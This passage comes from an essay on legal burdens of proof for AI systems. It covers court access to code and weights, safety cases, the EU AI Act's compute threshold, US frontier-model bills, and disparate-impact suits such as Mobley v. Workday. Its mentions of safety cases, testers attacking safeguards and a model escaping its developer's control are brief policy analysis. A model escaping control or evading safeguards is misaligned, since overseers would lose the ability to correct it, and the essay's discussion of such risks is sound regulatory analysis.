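In other cases, a claimant may need much less than the code. The claimants in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* accuse the health insurer of letting a program called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for elderly patients' care, although the patients' policies promised decisions by clinical staff. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide. The company asked to limit the first stage of disclosure to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, but the judge refused. According to Cen and colleagues, the claimants won access to documents about how the company designed and used nH Predict, but not to the program's data, rules or source code.

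The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted, and disciplined people who strayed. An email proving this might be enough for their claim, because it would be strong evidence that doctors were not really deciding, whatever the code contains. The program's widely reported error rate of about 90 percent is less helpful, because it comes from denials that patients overturned on appeal, and only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed.

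### Asking for evidence in order to get evidence

Chubbs had to explain what the code would reveal before he could see it. Cen and colleagues treat this circular demand as the central problem and call it the "privatization of proof" because private companies control the evidence. Pickett's lawyers overcame this demand mainly because a judge in another case had already opened FST's code to examination.

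The same difficulty arises outside criminal law. Derek Mobley says hiring software made by Workday rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. His lawyers asked for the data used to test the software for bias. Workday replied that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The judge accepted this answer, although Workday's own published fact sheet described statistical tests for bias. The lawyers also asked for records of who had applied and what happened to them. Workday said the records belonged to the employers, and the employers referred the lawyers back to Workday.

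Challengers are usually short of all seven resources that Cen and colleagues list as unevenly shared, from the model itself to computing power. Their more useful point is that one kind of access can often replace another. The pump patient may not need the weights if her expert can run thousands of made-up nights through the same version of the model and compare the results with the logs. A developer that wants to protect its weights may prefer to offer the test bench, even if that costs more.

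### Weighing a request

To settle such disputes, Cen and colleagues propose a test in three steps. The judge first compares what each side has. The test stops there if the challenger can already prove her claim, or if she could not prove it even with everything the developer has. Next, the judge compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would let her reproduce the basis of her claim. The request passes if

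benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline / risk of baseline

In the last step, the developer may offer a substitute if it serves the challenger's purpose equally well and its ratio is no worse.

The benefit is what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access herself. The risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. For the pump, the baseline might be time on the test bench and the surviving logs from that night. The figures below are invented.

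| What the patient asks for | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: test bench and that night's logs | $400,000 | 1% of $10 million = $100,000 | 4 |
| The same, plus reports of similar incidents | $900,000 | 2% of $10 million = $200,000 | 4.5 |
| The same, plus a copy of the weights and training data | $6 million | 5% of $60 million = $3 million | 2 |

She would get the incident reports but not the copy. If she asked instead to examine the weights on an isolated computer in a locked room, the chance of a leak might fall to 1 percent. The risk would then be $600,000 and the ratio would be 10, so the request would pass. She should propose that safeguard herself, because the developer offers alternatives only after a request has passed the second step.

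Awkwardly, the formula would let a developer defeat every larger request by making the smallest one very safe. If the test bench were so secure that the baseline risk was only $10,000, the baseline ratio would be 40. The incident reports would then fail, even though their usefulness and danger would not have changed.

Replication cost is also a doubtful measure of the value of evidence. Weights that cost $50 million to train count as a huge benefit even if the patient's expert can learn nothing from them. Cen and colleagues chose this measure partly because a judge cannot know in advance whether access will prove the claim.

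### When even the developer could not prove it

The first step of the test asks the judge to predict whether full access would help, and the test ends if it would not. This rule exists because nobody should have to open a system for an inspection that can't affect the result. It works well enough for ordinary software, which people wrote and other people can follow.

Requiring challengers to support a claim before they can inspect a neural network could exclude the claims that most need investigation. Rane argues that even the people who train the largest models do not understand exactly why a model made a particular decision, and that openness alone cannot fix this. If so, a patient who claims that the model "had learned to disregard" low readings may be refused access because even the developer could not prove that. Developers would then find it easier to keep challengers out of the models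 they understand least.

She can avoid much of this by choosing her claim carefully. With the developer's access, she could find out whether the model orders insulin on readings below 70 and whether the installed version matched the manual. A court that needs to know only whether the pump was defective doesn't need an account of the model's internal procedure. The causal question is harder, because neither she nor the developer has the readings that reached the model at 2.05. Under a strict reading of the rule, she would get no access on that point, even though the test bench could still show how the model treats sudden lows on other nights.

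The strict reading also assumes that people know beforehand what an inspection will find. No defendant could have said that FST contained an undisclosed step, and the Idaho claimants asked for test records that did not exist. A better rule would stop the test only if the developer showed that access had no reasonable prospect of changing the outcome.

Even in a product built around a neural network, some of the important parts are ordinary code. The third explanation for what happened that night is that the software carrying readings from the sensor to the pump's model passed on an old value. A programmer could find such a fault by reading a few hundred lines of code. The case for inspection is therefore strongest for the software around the network, which selects, converts and discards data much as FST did.

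### What developers have to lose

Disclosure can't be undone. Perlin told the California court that Cybergenetics had invested millions of dollars over 20 years, and that a competitor with the source code could easily copy the program. A neural network's weights are even more exposed, since a single stolen file may contain most of what a company spent years producing. Small risks add up across cases. If each case independently carries a 1 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 cases is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Disclosure could also endanger patients, because someone who studied a medical pump's code could learn how to make it give an overdose.

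The privacy objection concerns people who are not in court. To find out how the model handled sudden lows, the patient's expert would want records from thousands of other users, showing when they slept, ate and fell ill. None of them agreed to this, and an unusual pattern can sometimes identify a person even after names are removed. OpenAI has raised a similar objection in copyright suits, where newspapers wanted it to keep and hand over users' chats.

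Letting a challenger inspect a system is also expensive. Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's code. That is about 17,000 hours, or $5.1 million at an assumed $300 an hour. A developer would also have to pay people to find documents, check them for legal privilege and supervise visitors. An order to allow inspection could force a small company to settle a worthless claim, because settling would cost less than complying and winning the case.

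These objections are serious, but the party that raises them usually controls the figures. In litigation over MiDAS, a Michigan program that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud, the state agency proposed to produce claimants' records by opening each screen, printing it and scanning the paper. The other side's lawyers thought a single database query would be enough. The judge could not settle the technical question without hearing from both sides' computer staff, but refused to treat the most burdensome method as the starting point just because the agency controlled the data.

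Perlin's estimate that reading the code would take eight and a half years also helped Pickett. Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert view the code under supervision and take notes by hand, and the New Jersey court thought the estimate showed how useless this would be. Adams wanted to run, search and test the program, which takes far less time than reading every line.

### Locked rooms and neutral experts

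Companies suing one another over software have long shown each other their code under protective orders. California's rules for criminal cases let a judge vet each expert, and normally bar one whose business interests compete with the software owner's. Patent litigants also narrow what the expert sees. Spearman, in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law on Motion to Compel TrueAllele*, describes how a specialist first identifies the functions that matter, and a programmer then reviews those parts. This reduces cost and exposes less of the code, but it works better for a known dispute than for finding unexpected problems like FST's hidden step, which nobody would have thought to list for review.

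The terms of access can also defeat its purpose. Before *Pickett* reached the appeal court, the prosecution had insisted on $3 million of insurance and automatic liability of $1 million if anyone mishandled the code, even by accident. The court noted that northern California's model order for patent cases, in which the secrets can be worth far more, imposes no such liability and lets experts print parts of the code. It sent the case back for the trial judge to write a workable order, which he could enforce through contempt of court.

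A court can also appoint its own expert. American federal judges have this power, and English judges can tell both sides to share one. The court could then show the weights to one neutral person instead of two rival teams, which would also help a patient who couldn't afford an expert. But Toyota's opponents kept looking after the obvious checks found nothing, and a neutral expert has less reason to do that. If the parties can't see what the expert saw, mistakes will be hard to catch. Few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for the companies involved.

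The EU's Court of Justice gave the judge a different role in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a mathematical formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. So the company can't refuse on its own authority, much as a defendant can't under Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive. But the explanation still comes from the company, and the customer has no right to test whether it is true.

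### Evaluators whom developers invite

Some leading developers let outsiders test their models without a court order. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has tested OpenAI's models.

Testing by invited outside evaluators shows that a developer can give outsiders some access on terms it accepts, which weakens any claim that access is impossible. But it gives a challenger no rights, because the developer decides whom to invite and what they may examine. An injured person cannot send the evaluators to investigate a particular output.

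The evaluators' reports could still help such a person get past the circular demand. Chubbs lost because his side could not give a concrete reason to think the code would matter. A published finding that a model mishandles a certain kind of input would supply one, as the FST review did for Pickett. But if the developer could remove confidential details before publication, even a small cut might make the report useless for this purpose. If a report on the pump described a fault with sudden lows but left out the software version, the patient could not tell whether her pump had it.

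## The view that the developer must prove safety before use

Inspecting the pump's model after the seizure may show who should pay, but it cannot prevent the seizure. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and pesticides have long required companies to show that a product is safe enough before anyone uses it. If the evidence leaves too much doubt, the product stays off the market. Supporters of this view want the same rule for AI systems that could do serious harm.

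Supporters of this view argue that only the developer can carry the burden of proof before release, because only the developer has the product and the test results. They add that the developer can still change the design cheaply at that stage. Their best argument is that money can't repair some harms. A court can order the developer of a medical pump to compensate an injured patient, but no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic that its model had helped someone start.

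The pump would already face such a rule. In the EU, its developer would need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities approve to assess products. In the United States, the developer would need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The patient's pump had presumably passed, but these decisions are based on how pumps behave across many users rather than on a single event like the one in the bedroom at 2.05.

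### No data, no market

Article 5 of REACH, the European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, is titled "No data, no market". It bars a company from making or importing a tonne or more of a substance a year without registering it. To register, the company must submit data on the substance's properties, with more required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes, it must also assess the risks and describe how users can control them.

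The European Chemicals Agency can register a chemical without approving it. It first checks only that the file is complete, and it must examine at least 20 percent of files more closely. For most chemicals, REACH therefore gives the company something like a burden of production. The company bears the burden of persuasion only for substances on a special list, which includes some carcinogens. To keep using one of these, a company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict any other substance, the authorities must still show that the risk is unacceptable.

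American pesticide law goes further. Nobody may sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency has registered it, and the applicant must show that it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a test that weighs harm against benefits. The manufacturer keeps the burden of persuasion as long as the product is on sale. To cancel a registration, the agency must first produce some evidence of a problem, and the manufacturer must then show that the pesticide still meets the test.

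Under California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, a business may expose people to a chemical on the state's list of carcinogens and reproductive toxins, but it must warn them unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For a carcinogen, that generally means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. Someone who sues the business must prove the exposure but not any harm.

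That burden can be hard to meet even when the risk is low. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that Starbucks and other coffee sellers had not justified an exemption for acrylamide, which forms when beans roast. State scientists reviewed the research, found that it did not show that coffee causes cancer, and exempted coffee the following year. Many businesses post a warning sign instead of trying to prove safety, because a sign costs less than a study, and Californians now see so many signs that each one means little.

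Lawyers often trace such rules to the precautionary principle, which REACH cites. In the mild form that governments accepted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version doesn't assign a burden of proof, but a stronger one places it on whoever wants to go ahead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that, taken literally, the strong version forbids every option, because keeping a product off the market has risks too. This objection doesn't apply to pesticide law, because regulators also count a pesticide's benefits.

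### When the regulator had to prove the danger

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at much higher levels, but very little evidence about its effects at around 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that since nobody knew of a safe level, the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

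The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Four of the justices in the majority held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. As a rough guide, they said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from chlorinated water would not be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour might well be. OSHA then produced numerical estimates and adopted the same limit in 1987.

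The EPA fared worse with asbestos, which everybody agreed was deadly. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned nearly all asbestos products, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Toxic Substances Control Act required the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the agency had not shown that labels or partial limits would be inadequate. The judges also thought some of the bans far too expensive. The bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost about a quarter of a billion dollars and, on the agency's own figures, prevent fewer than half as many deaths as swallowed toothpicks would cause over the same period.

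Under that Act, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the agency, unless the agency objected. It did not have to run safety tests first. To demand tests, the agency generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which is hard to do without tests. Cen and colleagues describe the same circular problem in requests for access to AI systems.

Congress changed this in 2016. The EPA must now rule on a new chemical's risk before production starts, and if it has too little information to do so, it must restrict the chemical. It can also order tests more easily. For chemicals already on sale, Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the agency to judge the risk without considering cost, but the agency still has to show that the risk is unreasonable. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos American companies were importing,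 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos.

### What a safety case contains

For AI, supporters of this view often speak of "affirmative safety", meaning that the developer presents evidence of safety instead of waiting for somebody to find a danger. The usual format is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

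The author of a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one can rest on evidence. Suppose a million people use the insulin pump, and the developer claims that it will give a dangerous dose at low glucose no more than about 40 times a year among all of them. It might support this with three smaller claims:

- the model orders such a dose on only one night in 10,000;
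- a separate limiter blocks all but one in 1,000 of those orders;
- the model and the limiter fail independently.

If all three are true, a dangerous dose gets through on one night in ten million, or about 37 times a year. Bench tests could support the first claim, and testing the limiter with bad orders could support the second. The third is easy to overlook. If the limiter relies on the same glucose reading as the model, an old value passed on by the connecting software will cause errors in both. If one wrong order in ten has this cause, ten dangerous doses get through every night, or 3,650 a year. A reviewer who asked for proof of independence might have found this fault, which neither side has raised in court.

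The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, could argue that the model is incapable of helping anyone make a biological weapon, that safeguards would stop it from helping, or that it would refuse even without safeguards. Skilled testers can check the first argument by trying to get such help from the model, and others can check the second by attacking the safeguards. The third is the hardest to support, because a model that refuses in every test may still comply in an untested situation, and methods for examining its internal states also have limits.

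OpenAI introduced safety cases for its models in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The earlier review matters because a model can do damage while it is still inside the company. But OpenAI imposed this requirement on itself, and an outsider who thinks a safety case is weak cannot use the requirement to stop a release.

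### The EU's ten-to-the-twenty-fifth presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, and a model with twice as many weights trained on the same text would exceed it.

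Under the Act, the provider (the developer or whoever else puts the model on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may try to rebut the classification with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, the classification stands, so the provider carries something like the burden of persuasion. For a model below the threshold, the Commission must justify the classification, using criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users.

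The presumption concerns what a model can do, not whether it is dangerous. A provider whose model is classified this way must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but needs nobody's approval to release it. The number of training operations is also a crude measure of ability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Those have improved since lawmakers chose the threshold, so the presumption now covers models far less capable than the most advanced ones, though the Commission can raise the threshold.

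Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses access, but it still has to build the case for a recall.

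### Approval or a court order

The United States has moved towards licensing AI models without passing a licensing law. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary government review of frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. Then in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". In August five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If developers can't tell what the standards are, they can hardly prove that a model meets them.

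*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test each model against government standards before staff or the public used it. The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations for evaluation and set no binding federal safety standards.

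Anthropic had meanwhile circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. To have a model suspended, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A first suspension would last 45 days, and outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

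| Proposal | Before release | To stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | The regulator can withhold approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test it against government standards | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican |
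| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate it | The government can block it | Revised by one of its two original leaders |
| Anthropic's draft | No approval; outside evaluations at intervals | Commerce must persuade a court of an imminent risk | No sponsor or bill number |

The proposals differ most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and nobody can make that estimate more precise. An approval rule would make the company wait to release the model until the regulator has enough evidence, but Anthropic's draft would let the company release it, because a 30 percent chance that the danger exists would be a weak basis for calling it imminent.

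Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would also have to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. The draft added to an already heavy burden by not telling the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use, an omission that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out.

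Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that those are ordinary dangers, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would let the government block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

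Cimino's worry about abuse is fair for a company whose models the government had pulled with little explanation. But judicial review doesn't require the government to bear the burden of proof from the start. A law could let the regulator block a model for a few weeks on modest evidence and require much stronger evidence to keep it blocked. The comparison with chemicals can also support either side, since the maker of a new chemical in America must now wait for the EPA's finding.

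None of this is law. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, and Cimino welcomed further discussion of the rest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico's report did not mention any plan to introduce the draft. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Schiff would have to introduce MONITOR again a month after first introducing it. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had also been working on a bill with a duty of care for AI companies. A duty of care alone usually requires someone other than the company to prove a breach.

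### How much safety to prove

Few safety rules demand absolute proof. Pesticide law tolerates reasonable risks, and even Proposition 65 allows one cancer case in 100,000. Most rules therefore avoid the critics' objection that demanding proof would ban everything new because nobody can prove a product safe.

People have not agreed on a comparable figure for AI, and testing alone cannot establish a very low failure rate. By the same arithmetic as for the pump, three million realistic test conversations without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about one in a million. At that rate, a chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day could still fail a thousand times daily. Several layers of protection can support a lower figure than tests of one layer, as in the pump's safety case, but only to the extent that the layers fail independently.

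The developer has to prove that the risk is below some limit, not just that the model is probably harmless. A developer facing that 30 percent chance could truthfully make the weaker claim, but it would not be enough assurance for an aircraft passenger. The Benzene opinion put the burden on the regulator but also defined it in terms of risk. OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, not that any particular worker would probably fall ill.

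### Waiting has victims too

Some people will suffer while a useful product waits for approval. If a new insulin pump would prevent 500 episodes of severe low blood sugar a year and cause 50, each year of delay results in a net 450 more episodes. A regulator may pay too little attention to this harm because patients never find out that an unapproved pump would have prevented their seizures, whereas those injured by an approved pump can complain to the newspapers.

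Supporters can reply that putting the burden on the regulator causes delay too. The benzene limit came seven years after the Court's decision and the asbestos ban took decades, and workers breathed both substances in the meantime. Rules can also be phased in. When REACH took effect, companies could keep selling many of the chemicals they already sold and had until 2018 to register them.

For AI, the balance depends on the system. A year's delay is much easier to justify for a model that might help someone start an epidemic than for a pump with good trial results. Legislation can also be slow, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem.

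### Evidence that the developer writes

The strongest objection to this view is that a developer who has to prove safety also chooses the tests and writes the report. In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested pesticides and drugs for many American manufacturers, invented some of its animal results. Regulators found hundreds of its studies worthless, and a jury convicted three of its executives of fraud in 1983.

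A safety case can also be bad without fraud. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had produced a safety case a couple of years earlier. An official review later found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as a formality. An outside adviser had supported the safety case even though about 40 percent of the hazards in it were unresolved.

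After the laboratory scandal, regulators continued to accept companies' tests but required laboratories to keep raw data, follow set procedures and admit inspectors. Comparable rules for AI could require developers to keep every test result, including the bad ones, and to let others repeat the important tests.

People disagree more about who should evaluate the developer's system. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards written by the government instead of the companies. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards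 meeting the objection, because the government would run the tests itself. The government would then need enough skilled people, and it would take on part of the proof that this view assigns to the developer. Celeste Maloy, the Act's Republican sponsor, still wants developers to "show they've done their homework", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

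Even a biased safety case could help the pump patient decide what to allege. If a court orders the developer to disclose it, and she reads in it that the limiter rejects any reading more than ten minutes old, her expert can test that precise claim.

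## The view that results should be proved and mechanism left aside

The patient's expert could test the pump's limiter without understanding the neural network it guards. A sixth view is that courts and regulators should settle most disputes about AI systems in the same way, by deciding what a system did and whom it harmed, and leaving aside how it computed its outputs.

Supporters of this view argue that the patient's seizure is equally bad whether the model discounted a low reading or never received it. People can also measure results without opening the system, by counting doses, rejections or crashes. And societies already trust experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital relies on a surgeon's exams, supervised practice and record of outcomes, and on the threat of a lawsuit or loss of licence. Supporters conclude that nobody should have to prove an AI system's internal procedure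 either. A court could then decide a case even when neither side can establish that procedure.

### Trusting software as we trust surgeons

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the decision to let people use an AI system. It proposes replacing the demand for an explanation with "calibrated verification". Permission would cover one stated use and rest on checks that outsiders can make. It would also require monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and conditions set in advance for withdrawing the system. All six elements are compulsory, so excellent test results could not make up for the lack of a way to appeal.

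They limit permission to one use because good results on one task are poor evidence of how AI will do on another. In an experiment they cite, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on one harder problem, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution than those who didn't.

They argue against relying on explanations by citing a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal states and how well the model's answers reflected them. So if the patient's expert found a signal for low glucose inside the pump's model, he could not assume that it had affected the dose. But if the pump had saved its internal states from that night, the signal might show that a low reading had reached the model, which would refute the developer's story about the sensor.

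A 2024 review found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States included a prospective study of how the device performed after sale. Some companies may monitor their devices without mentioning it in those documents. Still, it makes little sense to trust a device as we trust a surgeon if nobody keeps a record of its outcomes.

The comparison with surgeons is also incomplete, because a lawyer can ask a surgeon in court why she cut where she did. Her answer may be mistaken or self-serving, but it is evidence of whether she took care. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable, because training finds whatever works, and that rules that depend on perfect explanations will age badly. That is a good reason not to demand a complete explanation, but courts seldom need one. A narrower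 fact, such as which reading reached the model, may be enough.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it was not careless. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit its owner in the forehead. California's Supreme Court held that manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products, and most American states adopted similar rules. The injured person normally still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, as under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

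For some unusually dangerous activities, American law also drops the requirement to prove a defect. A company that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the damage even if the explosives worked perfectly and everybody was careful. A neighbour whose wall cracked has to prove only that the blast caused it.

The American compensation programme for vaccine injuries goes further still by presuming that a listed vaccine caused a listed injury if the injury began within a set time after vaccination, such as four hours for a severe allergic reaction. The programme pays unless the government proves another cause, and a tax on each dose funds it. A legislature could write a similar list for AI devices, though it would first need enough data to decide which injuries to include.

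### From unequal rates to a better method

Disparate-impact law applies the same idea to discrimination. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces it to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. Black workers met these requirements much less often, and nothing showed that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were illegal whatever the company had intended.

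In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The applicant must first prove that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, sex, religion or national origin. The burden of persuasion then shifts to the employer, which must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the burden returns to the applicant, who can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

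The applicant must normally identify which part of a hiring process caused the disparity. If she can show that the parts "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Congress wrote this exception before employers used neural networks, but it suits a network that combines a CV, a test and a recorded interview into one score, because the network may have no separate parts to examine.

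Suppose a program screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and recommends 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 80 percent as a sign of adverse impact. If the program treated both groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a million. With 100 men and 100 women and the same rates, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so it would be weak evidence of unequal treatment.

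The employer might prove that the program favours unbroken careers because people who have them stay longer. The women could reply with a version of the program that ignores career breaks, recommends 280 men and 250 women, and selects staff who stay just as long. They would win without anyone explaining the network's calculations, though their expert would probably need access to the original program to build the new version.

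The overall rates could also mislead. The same totals could come from a program that recommended men and women at identical rates for each job:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for warehouse jobs | 800 | 440 |
| Recommended for them (35%) | 280 | 154 |
| Applied for office jobs | 200 | 560 |
| Recommended for them (10%) | 20 | 56 |
| Recommended in total | 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |

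The gap here exists because more women applied for the office jobs, for which the program recommended fewer applicants of either sex. So even a case about results can require an argument about what caused them.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit over Workday's hiring software is testing this approach on AI. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats Workday's recommendation system as one "unified policy", even though employers can switch its features on or off. Lin thought evidence common to all the applicants could show whether the system disadvantaged older people. But she also expected evidence on how the system works, because Workday might blame any disparity on the employers' preferences.

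The federal age discrimination law is less favorable to plaintiffs than Title VII. Title VII's provision on inseparable processes does not apply to it, and an employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

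Mobley's side has struggled to get the results as well as the code. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She held that legal privilege protected Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. She also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant records. But she ordered Workday to disclose its own workforce reports, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

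Workday now relies on the missing data in its defence. On 10 November it opposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability, and asked Lin to break up the group suing over age, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the group's members. Workday also says the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. In 2025 Lin thought graduation years could often stand in for age.

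Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Comparing rejection rates would give strong evidence, but Workday compares statements by people who joined the lawsuit, presumably because employers had turned them down. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

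### Federal enforcement

Applicants like Mobley depend on private and state lawsuits, because the federal government has stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give these cases low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) ordered its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood recount in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

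On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal results alone, regardless of an employer's likely intent, pressures employers to take race into account. Knappenberger reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026) that the office would presume selection procedures to be job-related and accept any practice that is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which makes the employer prove business necessity.

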